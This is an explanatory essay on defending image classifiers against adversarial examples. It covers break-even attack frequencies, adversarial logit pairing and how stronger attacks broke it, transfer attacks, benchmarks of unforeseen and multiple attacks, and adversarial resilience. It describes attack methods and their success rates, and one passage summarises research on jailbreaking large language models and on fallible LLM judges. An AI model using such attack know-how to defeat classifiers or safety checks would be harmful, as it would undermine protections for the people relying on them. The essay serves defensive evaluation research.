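A defence that lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 2 points and raises accuracy on attacked pictures by 38 is worth using if attackers supply more than 5% of the pictures. If both changes are 10 points, it is worth using only if attackers supply more than half.

Gilmer and colleagues gave an example with a break-even frequency of 7.1%, or about one picture in 14. The defence was adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, developed for ImageNet classifiers. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and answers with the class that scores highest. In adversarial training, a picture and its perturbed copy have the same label, but nothing indicates that they are versions of one picture. Logit pairing adds a penalty if their logits differ. For a batch of m pictures, training minimises

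$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\left(f(x_i),f(\tilde x_i)\right)$$

where J is the usual loss in adversarial training, f(x) is the list of logits for picture x, and x̃ is the perturbed copy. L measures the difference between the two lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues tested the defence against white-box attackers who could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and tried to make the network give a specific wrong label. The undefended network classified 0.7% of the altered pictures correctly and the defended network 27.9%, so g was 27.2 points. The defended network's clean accuracy was 72%. A break-even frequency of 7.1% implies that c was about 2.1 points and that the undefended network's clean accuracy was about 74%.

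The comparison also included a network adversarially trained on a mixture of clean and altered pictures. It was more accurate on clean pictures than the logit-pairing network and more robust than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice at any attack frequency. Each network's average accuracy falls linearly as attacks become more common, and the lines for the other two networks cross at an attack frequency of 7.1%. A third network that doesn't beat both of them at that frequency can't beat both at any other. The mixed network's accuracy under attack was only 3.9%, which is 3.2 points higher than the undefended network's, so to beat both at the crossing, its clean accuracy could be no more than about a quarter of a point below the undefended network's.

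By the same formula, if the undefended model fails under every attack, the most robust models in Bunzel's comparison break even at about 7% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on ImageNet.

### How a stronger attack removed the gain

In the month that Gilmer and colleagues published their example, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported that the defence's accuracy under attack was 0.6%, not the claimed 27.9%. The evaluation code released by Kannan and colleagues ran the attack for 20 steps by default, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of the standard attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. It made the network give the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the network's accuracy was 0.1%.

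Logit pairing slowed the attack without stopping it. The attack follows the slope of the loss, and Engstrom and colleagues found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss bumpier close to a picture. The attack then needed more steps to succeed, but an attacker who works offline usually has time for them.

The defended network's accuracy under the stronger attack is 0.6%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network, so g is slightly negative. The formula then gives a break-even frequency above 100%, which means no attack frequency justifies the loss of clean accuracy. Even if the stronger attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the break-even frequency would be about 78%.

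Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also objected, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, that the tested network had been trained on clean pictures with logit pairing added, whereas Kannan's group mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

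Mosbach and colleagues attacked another released model, adapted to a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. In networks they trained on that dataset themselves, adding logit pairing to training on half clean and half altered pictures raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The addition therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of pictures are attacked. When all the training pictures were altered, it raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2, so it helps only if more than about 95% are attacked. Logit pairing may give some protection, but far less than Kannan and colleagues first reported.

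Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much the break-even frequency depends on the attack used in testing. The weak attack took 10 steps from one random starting point, and the strong one took 400 steps from each of 100 starting points. Both could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, is related to logit pairing but takes less computation. The last two columns compare each defence with an undefended network that had 83.0% accuracy on clean images and 0% under either attack.

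| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under weak attack | Under strong attack | Break-even, weak | Break-even, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% | 5% | 43% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% | 33% | 52% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 52% | 72% |

A developer who expected attackers to supply 10% of pictures would have chosen logit squeezing after testing with the weak attack, but no defence after testing with the strong one. A weak test usually underestimates the break-even frequency, which is the share of attacked pictures above which a defence reduces total error. The underestimate is largest for defences that merely obstruct the attack used in the test.

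### Unequal costs and several attackers

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacker's picture does k times as much harm as one on an ordinary picture, the break-even frequency becomes

$$p^{*}=\frac{c}{c+k\,g}$$

NIST's test of a morph-resistant algorithm shows how much k can matter. Compared with a generic face matcher, the algorithm turned away 10 more honest travellers in every 100 and accepted about 34 fewer morphs in every 100. If turning away a traveller were as bad as admitting an impostor, the algorithm would be worth using only if more than 23% of travellers carried morphs. If admitting an impostor is a thousand times as bad, it is worth using when more than about one traveller in 3,400 carries one. Even if attacks are rare, border agencies may therefore reasonably accept a loss of accuracy that would not be justified in software for sorting a photo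 album.

When there are several kinds of attacker, each has its own share p_i, relative harm k_i and gain g_i. The defence is worth using if

$$\sum_i p_i\,k_i\,g_i\;>\;\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big)\,c$$

The gain is negative for any attacker whom the defence helps. The gain is −c for an attacker who submits random ordinary pictures, because that attacker benefits from every extra mistake.

The hypothetical defence described earlier cuts the success rate of small pixel changes from 99% to 30%, but raises that of drawn lines from 60% to 70% and test error from 2% to 8%. If all mistakes are equally serious and every attacker makes small pixel changes, the defence breaks even when 8% of inputs are attacked. If half of the attackers draw lines instead, the average reduction in attack success falls from 69 percentage points to 29.5, and the break-even frequency rises to 17%. If more than about 87% draw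 lines, the defence does more harm than good however often attacks occur. An estimate of how often attacks will occur is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't also know what kind to expect.

### When attackers respond to the defence

These calculations fix p before the developer chooses a model, but attackers may look at the model before deciding whether and how to attack. Goodfellow noted that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks. Using the original figures for logit pairing, if attackers supplied 5% of the pictures sent to the undefended network but only 2% of those sent to the defended one, the average accuracies would be 70.4% and 71.1%, respectively. The defended network would do better, even though both frequencies are below 7.1%, because it would deter some attacks.

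Attackers can also stay and change their method, which makes a defence less valuable than a fixed p suggests. In the example with the drawn lines, an attacker facing an undefended model will prefer small pixel changes, which work 99% of the time. Against the defended model, the attacker will switch to lines, which work 70% of the time. The defence therefore lowers the attacker's success rate by 29 points, although a test with pixel changes alone would show a drop of 69.

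Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured a similar response in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs the perturbation on a substitute model, or surrogate. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did best on average when the surrogate and the target were either both defended or both undefended. The table shows average error rates on CIFAR-10 under one of the stronger attacks.

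| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Without an attack, the defended targets were 6.3 percentage points less accurate. A developer who assumes that attackers use undefended surrogates, as most earlier tests did, will calculate a break-even frequency of 8%. If attackers always use defended surrogates, the break-even frequency is about 95%, because the defence then barely reduces error. If attackers know whether the target is defended and choose a matching surrogate, adding the defence lowers the error rate from 85.6% to 29.5%, and the break-even frequency is 10%. This last calculation suits attackers who can respond to the developer's choice. Its result is close to the first only by chance, because it depends on how well the attackers' second-best method works.

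Fenaux and colleagues also asked if developers should hide whether they use a defence. They modelled the choice as a game in which every picture comes from an attacker. In the CIFAR-10 table, a defended target has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the developer gains nothing from secrecy. On ImageNet, when the surrogate was defended, the same attack caused more errors in defended targets (36.4%) than in undefended ones (34.8%). The developer's best strategy was therefore to choose at random and use an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowered the error rate from 36.4% to 36.1%. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most about one percentage point.

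Fenaux and colleagues conclude that openness can conflict with security. The conflict is narrow, however. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a developer can publish the 21.5% figure and keep the whole benefit, as long as attackers can't tell which model is in use when they attack. The loss comes from revealing which model is in use or from having to stick to one.

### Probabilities or the worst case

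David Ríos Insua and colleagues developed adversarial risk analysis, a way of assigning probabilities to the actions of opponents who respond to one's choices. A model developer considers what each kind of attacker might want and know and what resources it might have, estimates what that attacker would probably do against each candidate model, and averages the losses. The analysis therefore produces an estimate of how often each model would be attacked, which can differ between models.

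The developer only needs to know whether attacks are more or less frequent than the break-even frequency. This helps because nobody has good figures for these probabilities, and the records of real attacks leave out too many cases to supply them. If a defence breaks even when 7% of pictures are attacks, and the actual share is somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, the hundredfold uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. It matters a great deal if k is uncertain too, as it would be at a border, because the break-even frequency could then fall anywhere between 0.01% and 1%.

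The expected-loss calculation also gives a reason to treat test error and robustness differently. A developer can measure c on a test set before deployment, but the benefit depends on p, which must be forecast, and on g, which a test can measure only for the attacks it includes. The presumption of Gilmer and colleagues amounts to treating the benefit as small until someone gives reasons for a higher figure. This is sensible when attacks are rare and do ordinary harm, but harder to defend when one successful attack would be disastrous, since a large k can outweigh a small p.

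A developer who does not trust any probabilities can instead choose the model f whose worst result over a set A of possible attackers is least bad:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{a\in A}\;\text{loss}(f,a)$$

In the example with the drawn lines, the worst attacker succeeds 99% of the time against the undefended model and 70% of the time against the defended one. The rule therefore favours the defended model, no matter how rare attacks are or how many ordinary pictures that model gets wrong.

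The answer depends on which attackers are in A. If the developer adds an attacker who can make any change that leaves the content clear, and who beats both models every time, the two models tie at 100% and the rule no longer favours either. If the developer leaves that attacker out because no model can stop them, the developer ignores a real threat. The worst case can also be one that no attacker would cause, because an attacker with a targeted goal gains nothing from most mistakes. The rule works best if something outside the model limits what attackers can do, and if a single successful attack does so much harm that its probability hardly matters.

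### Learning from attacks as they occur

A developer can let attackers show what they can do and update the model each time, instead of guessing in advance. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) works out when this is certain to succeed. The learner knows its model class, which is the collection of all models it could end up with (such as every possible setting of one network's parameters), but not which changes attackers can make to a picture. The paper considers problems with two labels, and its main results assume that at least one model in the class withstands every change the attackers can make.

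The number of attacks the learner may need depends on the Littlestone dimension of the model class, which is defined by a game. In each round, an opponent shows the learner a picture, the learner predicts one of two labels, and the opponent declares the other label correct. At least one model in the class must agree with every label declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds the opponent can continue against the best possible learner.

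Suppose a rule labels a picture "day" if its average brightness exceeds a cutoff, and there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. The best learner predicts using the middle of the remaining cutoffs, so each mistake rules out half of them, and the opponent can force exactly 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can be any number, the opponent can keep forcing mistakes forever, and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

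Montasser and colleagues showed that if a learner finds out the correct label after every successful attack and updates the model, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension of the model class. Each successful attack is a mistake on a picture that some model in the class labels correctly, so it counts as a round of the game that defines the dimension. The limit holds whatever changes the attackers can make, even if they know the current model.

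Some attacks are also provably unavoidable. With 1,024 cutoffs, some attackers can succeed about five times against any learner, even one that knows exactly which ordinary pictures to expect. In the proof, each cutoff corresponds to a different set of changes that attackers might be able to make. The learner has to find out which set is the real one, and can learn only a little from each attack. For other classes, the proven minimum number of successful attacks can be far smaller than the Littlestone dimension, and the true number may lie anywhere between the two.

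To protect a model before releasing it, a developer needs a program that carries out attacks. In the simplest method, the learning algorithm runs this program against the current model on each training picture. Whenever an attack succeeds, the algorithm adds the altered picture, with its true label, to the training data and updates the model. It repeats this until a full pass through the pictures produces no successful attack. If the program finds every attack that exists and there are enough training pictures, the finished model will also withstand nearly all attacks on new pictures.

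A perfect attack program is generally too slow to be practical. If the program is imperfect, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same program, without any changes. This is a serious restriction, because the accuracy of a network trained with logit pairing collapsed when the attack took more steps.

The theory makes precise the idea that it helps to know an attacker's constraints. A learner with a full description of the possible changes can learn to withstand them even in some classes with an infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the rules with an arbitrary cutoff. Access to attacks alone, even perfect ones, doesn't guarantee this. Montasser and colleagues conclude that researchers should not take information about the attacker for granted.

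For a large network, the limit on successful attacks is too high to be reassuring. A network with 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 320 million possible settings. Since the best learner can rule out at least half of the remaining settings after each mistake, attackers can succeed at most 320 million times. The true number may be far lower, but nobody has proved this. Montasser and colleagues also say their methods may not yet be easy to use in practice.

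The learner must also detect each successful attack. A phishing detector that scores a fake page as harmless doesn't send it to an analyst, so nobody corrects the mistake. And the system's owner must be able to tolerate the attacks that the learner learns from. An email provider can let a few hundred spam messages through while its filter adapts, but the owner of a stolen phone may lose everything on it the first time a thief gets in.

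### What a narrower assumption buys

A developer who can rule out some attackers may be able to keep much more clean accuracy. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argued in *PubDef* that the white-box attacker assumed in most research is unrealistic, because strong attacks take expertise in both machine learning and the task. They assumed instead that attackers design perturbations on publicly available models and hope that these transfer to the target. Their defence, also called PubDef, prepares a model for such attacks by treating the problem as a game between attacker and defender.

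"PubDef: Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models" tests a defence, PubDef, against attacks crafted on 24 public models with 11 methods, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, PubDef kept an accuracy of 62% under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model, and it lost almost no clean accuracy. When the loss is that small, a defence is worth having even if transfer attacks are very rare, provided that it doesn't make the model more vulnerable to other attacks.

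Adversarial training could be the better choice if some attackers have full knowledge of the model. Suppose these attackers always defeat PubDef but defeat the adversarially trained model only 70% of the time. PubDef would still be more accurate under attack if transfer attacks made up more than about 54% of all attacks. PubDef is also more accurate on clean pictures, so counting those would lower the threshold.

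Newer results suggest that adversarial training may now do better than 36% against transfer attacks. Fenaux and colleagues tested 17 defended ImageNet models, which classified about 64% of pictures correctly on average under the strongest attack tried. The results are not directly comparable, because the newer study used other models and fewer surrogates, and averaged over many targets. But some of PubDef's lead in 2023 may be due to the models available for comparison.

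A defence can also fail because the attacker uses a different kind of surrogate from the one the defender assumed. Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier defence, had an accuracy of 66.6% on ImageNet against transfer attacks from models with little or no adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues reduced this to 47.1% by making the perturbations on their own logit-pairing network. Fenaux and colleagues found the same weakness in more recent tests on CIFAR-10, where the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points and the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2.

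Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker uses only public models, which excludes attackers who train a private surrogate or learn from the target's outputs. A company has some grounds for this assumption if it limits queries and publishes neither its model nor its training data, but not if the attacker can buy the product and experiment on it at home. PubDef's figures also cover only attackers who calculate perturbations, which the known phishers and illicit advertisers had little need to do.

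## Testing against many kinds of attacker

No single set of rules fits every company that might adopt a defence such as PubDef. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study a variety of rules and to give priority to those that apply to many valuable applications. If somebody later found a realistic attacker who is limited to small changes, they would still want this, and would favour practical work on that scenario over a broad study of hypothetical ones.

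Testing against varied attacks also matters because designers tend to optimise whatever score they compete on. The best defences against norm-bounded changes mostly work by training on those changes, and Gilmer and colleagues observed that these defences seemed not to carry over to other threat models. Some make a model weaker against other kinds of change. Attackers don't have to follow a benchmark's rules, and they can switch methods when one stops working.

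### Holding out a family of changes

Testing how well a defence works against new methods requires attacks that its designer did not train on. Gilmer and colleagues proposed collecting several families of changes that leave a picture's content intact, such as rotations, drawn lines and altered backgrounds, then training a model on some families and testing it on the others. The held-out families represent methods that attackers have yet to think of.

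A model's success against a family of attacks it has trained on is little evidence that it will withstand unfamiliar ones. Networks trained on the distorted text in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, can read that text better than people can, but this doesn't show that they could read text distorted in a new way.

The proposal also called for testing models on random changes before deliberate ones. Anyone can measure test error on randomly altered pictures without having to search for damaging changes, and weak searches had made many defences look better than they were. A model must also withstand random changes if it is to withstand deliberate attacks, because a skilled attacker can use random changes too. But a model may pass the test and still fail against someone who searches for damaging changes. Gilmer and colleagues called the method "more reliable, if still limited".

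They wanted a general measure of how much an image had been altered, from an invisible change to one that destroys the content. But the best similarity measures at the time relied on deep networks, whose robustness was what researchers wanted to test.

### Unforeseen attacks on ImageNet

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that holds out attacks in this way, but its attacks search for damaging changes. The benchmark is aimed at opponents such as online advertisers, who can alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones.

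The benchmark, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing. Fog and Snow draw weather over the picture, Gabor covers it with patterned noise, Elastic warps it, and JPEG alters its compressed form. The sixth changes pixel values within a limit on the total change (an l_1 limit). A program adjusts the settings of each effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to push the model towards a wrong label. A light snowfall adjusted this way exposed more weaknesses than a heavy random one.

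Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compared each model with the best they could achieve by adversarial training against the same attack. For an attack A at six strengths, a model's score is

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model at strength }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training against }A\text{ at strength }k}$$

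A score of 100 means the model does as well as models trained for that attack. Testing at six strengths matters because one model seemed to resist slight warping but failed when the warping was larger.

The table shows results on 100 of ImageNet's classes. The last column averages the scores for the six held-out attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Average unforeseen score |
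|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, up to 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 adds 17 points to the l-infinity score but takes almost 5 points off the average score against unforeseen attacks and 9 points off clean accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the l-infinity score would choose the higher limit and end up with a model overfitted to that attack.

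In the same table, robustness partly carried over to attacks not used in training. Even the model trained at 32/255 had more than twice the average unforeseen score of the ordinary one. Training against l_2 changes did better still, and improved the scores against every held-out attack except Fog. Adding l-infinity changes to this training doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Models trained for one particular attack could score above 80 against it, so there was still much room for improvement.

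A developer can also gain some protection without giving up accuracy. AugMix trains a model on random mixtures of simple image alterations, without using any attacks. It raised a standard network's average score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) greatly enlarged the benchmark in a later version of the paper. They wrote nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and based the main score on eight. Four of the eight come from the first version, and the others add wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, colour glitches and uneven pixelation. The new score is a model's plain average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. They checked with human participants that the images kept their content at this strength. The table also gives each model's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

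| Model | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 4/255 | Average of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, adversarially trained | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (polygons) |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarially trained | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (polygons) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG and polygons) |

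DINOv2, which was not trained to resist attacks, has the best average in the table and is more than 9 points more accurate on ordinary pictures than either adversarially trained model. A developer who expected unusual attacks might prefer it, although it does far worse than those two under small pixel changes. Kaufmann and colleagues found that progress on ordinary vision benchmarks had at least partly tracked robustness to unforeseen attacks. This fits the idea that low test error is a reasonable goal when the attacker is unknown, but the relationship is loose. ConvNeXt-V2 is more accurate than DINOv2 and less robust, and the last two models in the table have the same clean accuracy but averages of 22.3% and 1.6%.

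### Averages and the worst attack

ConvNeXt-V2's average of 19.2% is not reassuring given its JPEG result, because an attacker who finds the JPEG attack can use it every time. The average describes performance against attackers who pick one of the eight methods at random, which is a poor model of attackers who are trying to succeed.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, set out both ways of scoring. In terms of accuracy, for k attacks, with x_a as picture x after attack a, they are

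$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a}\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[f(x_a)=y]\right]\qquad\qquad\text{worst case}=\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a}\mathbf{1}[f(x_a)=y]\right]$$

In the second formula, the attacker may choose a different attack for each picture, so accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. If two attacks each fool a model on half of the pictures, and the halves don't overlap, the average accuracy is 50% and the worst-case accuracy is zero. Where security is critical, they consider the average less realistic than either the worst case or a third score, in which attackers apply several changes to one picture in turn.

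*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) was the largest comparison of this kind when it appeared, with 2,880 tests. It tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, warping and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Like Kang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the best that adversarial training could achieve against the same attack. They ranked models by both the average and the minimum of these ratios.

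The models had decent average accuracy, but in the worst case all of them did worse than random guessing. The highest worst-case accuracy was 3.3%, according to Dai, Xiang and colleagues. With ten classes, random guessing would be right 10% of the time whatever the attacker did to the picture. A model can do worse because its answer depends on the picture, which the attacker can change to cause a wrong answer.

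The worst case depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. With 20 strengths of each type, it is likely to be one of the strongest settings, which some attackers might be unable to use without spoiling their own picture. The benchmark therefore also measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. For example, a defence designed for l_2 changes of up to 0.50 should not lose most of its accuracy at 0.51.

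The benchmark can include attacks the defender already knows. Dai and colleagues distinguish defenders who know all, some or none of the attacks in the test. They consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, because attackers can use both known and new methods. ImageNet-UA, by contrast, forbids training on the attacks in its test.

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train against a single, very broad set of changes. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues did this in 2021 with perceptual adversarial training. They limited the size of the changes using a distance called LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures instead of comparing the pixels. Slight warps, colour shifts and pixel changes can all count as small by this measure, so one search can cover them all. The approach still depends on a neural network to measure similarity,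 as Gilmer and colleagues had feared such measures would. It also targets changes that people would hardly notice, while a pirate or an illicit advertiser can use obvious ones. Dai, Xiang and colleagues list it among existing approaches that can't guarantee satisfactory protection across a wide range of attacks.

### Bird or bicycle

Benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks give the attacker no chance to invent new ones. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which human attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. A defence would lose if it confidently gave the wrong label even once.

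The bird-or-bicycle task was chosen because people can reliably label any picture as a bird, a bicycle or unclear, and because existing models could already label every picture in an ordinary test set correctly. Failures would therefore be hard to blame on ambiguous pictures or weak models. A model could decline to answer when unsure, but it could not decline every time, because the rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

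Attackers would receive the complete model and its code. Each team could submit up to ten pictures a day. This limit mainly saves the judges' time, because attackers can test as many pictures as they like on their own copy. A picture would count only if every human judge agreed on what it showed. The organisers would publish the successful pictures, and a new defence could enter only if it withstood all those published so far. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to people who broke defences.

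Under these rules, a model fails if it makes a single confident mistake, however low its test error. Declining to answer also has drawbacks in a real product. A door can stay shut when its recognition system has low confidence, but a social network still has to publish the picture, block it or pay someone to look at it.

Brown and colleagues first opened a warm-up with three fixed attacks: two that change pixels without access to the model's internals, and one that moves and rotates the picture. They expected some entries to do well only against those three, which was one reason they wanted a contest with live attackers. The full contest was to start once defences could conclusively beat the fixed attacks.

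The contest's problem is still hard. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe even robustness to small norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved, and the contest would allow those changes along with all others. The contest is easier in one respect, because a model can withstand an attack by declining to answer, without identifying what the picture shows.

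### Judging a system by its recovery

If no model withstands every attack, a defender can still limit how long each new one works. Dai, Xiang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge defences partly by this, and they call the property adversarial resilience. A resilient system has to meet four conditions. It stays accurate on ordinary pictures, and it keeps its error under attacks it has met before below a threshold δ_k. When a new attack appears at time t, its error may rise, but only to a higher threshold δ_u. Within a short time Δt, an updated model must bring the error back down:

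$$\text{error}(M_t)\le\delta_u\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\text{error}(M_{t+\Delta t})\le\delta_k$$

How quickly a filter is retrained can matter more than how many attacks it misses at first. Suppose attackers send a filter 1,000 pictures a day using a new method. If the filter misses 30% of them and its owner takes 60 days to retrain it, 18,000 get through in that time. If another filter misses 90% but is retrained in two days, 1,800 get through. The first filter would still score higher on a benchmark of unforeseen attacks.

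A system cannot easily learn from the attacks it receives. The pictures arrive without correct labels or unaltered originals, and most training methods need at least one of these. Attackers who know that the system learns from its inputs can feed it misleading ones. A model that learns to resist a new attack may lose its resistance to an old one. Adversarial training also usually needs many examples. Dai, Xiang and colleagues suggest asking people to label a few suspicious pictures, and using methods from research on models that learn a series of tasks.

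They also propose an easier version, in which the defender learns what form the new attack takes, perhaps from a published paper or the company's own security team. The defender can then produce labelled examples from its own training pictures, so it no longer has to deal with missing labels or misleading inputs. Response time is measured only from when the defender learns of the attack. A company that never notices an attack can still pass, as long as its error stays below δ_u. This leaves out a large part of the problem for phishing detectors, because analysts never see their worst failures.

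Nobody had worked directly on the easier version when they wrote. They noted that a fair test would have to account for how long each update takes and the order in which attacks arrive, since a method may adapt more easily to one order than another.

### The case for norm-bounded research

One serious argument for testing with small, norm-bounded changes is that a computer can check the results. If a change is small enough, the altered picture still shows what the original showed, so the original label is still correct. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and note that no automatic method exists for most other possible pictures. The bird-or-bicycle contest, for example, needed a panel of people to judge every attack.

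Exact rules also let different groups compare results. Researchers used to test new attacks on a couple of well-known public models, and *RobustBench* (2020) warns that some attacks may have overfitted to those models. Its leaderboard made more than 80 models available for testing under the same rules. Schwinn and colleagues describe norm limits as "tractable but incomplete". They blame the field's slow progress mainly on careless evaluation and the pursuit of benchmark numbers. They want researchers to divide large problems into measurable parts, without requiring every paper to address a whole problem.

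Norm limits also make mistakes easier to spot, because a single number ranks attackers from weak to strong. It is harder to say whether fog is a stronger attack than a drawn line. Schwinn and colleagues cite 2019 guidance on evaluating defences, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for two checks. An attack with more computing time should do at least as well as one with less, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the picture with a different one. If a defence survives an unlimited attack, the attack is faulty. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker.

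Small changes may also be a sensible place to start. Rando and colleagues call robustness within a norm limit necessary but not sufficient for wider robustness. In a footnote to Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Goodfellow defends research on small changes as basic research, arguing that it can reveal fundamental shortcomings of deep networks and may later help with the kinds of security the paper discusses.

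The most recent evidence for this side comes from research on large language models, where attackers face looser rules. Rando and colleagues argue that problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to these models. An attacker may send a model any text, and succeeds by getting "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model can be wrong or open to attack itself. Skilled people still find stronger attacks than automatic searches do, so defenders can't generate the worst attacks for training or testing. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress.

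This is weaker evidence about image classifiers, because the move to language models both gave attackers more freedom and made the models' answers open-ended. Even against an unrestricted attacker, a classifier gives one of a fixed set of labels, and people can agree on whether a clear picture shows a bird. ImageNet-UA shows that researchers can allow attacks well beyond norm limits on pixels and still evaluate them automatically, as long as they check with people that the changes leave the content intact.

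Clear rules have not guaranteed sound results either, since the 18 defences that later work found less robust than first reported had all faced a precisely defined problem. Rando and colleagues themselves say that many evaluations still lack rigour. They also present the view that the field has finally turned to real security problems, which are expected to be difficult. They answer that papers should state whether they aim to study real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding. A badly defined problem can be worth studying for the first aim if the potential harm is clear, but the second aim calls for narrow, formal problems. Gilmer and colleagues asked for similar clarity in 2018, so the disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort.

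### Many threat models for the field, one for a product

Researchers benefit from testing against varied attacks because their results have to serve many products, but the developer of one product usually needs a single threat model that fits its attackers. A passport office worried about morphs gains nothing from a model that withstands coloured polygons, and if that protection lowers accuracy, the system will make more mistakes on honest travellers. A good average over eight attacks would be of almost no use to the office, since none of them resembles a morph.

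Gilmer and colleagues took a similar view of attackers who can submit any picture that looks real or carries their message. They advised defending against specific threats first and generalising later, because what such attackers can do varies so much between applications. The best solution may also lie outside the classifier. Apple's Face ID uses a depth map of the face as well as a picture, so a thief with a flat photograph also has to get past the depth check.

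A developer who is unsure about the attackers can still use benchmarks by selecting the tests that match what attackers could do, such as blurring an image to get it past a filter, and looking at the worst result among them. The remaining attacks should stay out of training, so that at least one test measures how the model performs on an unfamiliar attack.

No number of tests can show that an untested attack will fail. Suppose a model withstood all 19 of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues wrote, and that these were a random sample of everything attackers might try. At the usual 95% confidence level, the model could still fail against almost 15% of all attack types. Real attackers make matters worse because, instead of choosing at random, they look for methods that the tests left out.
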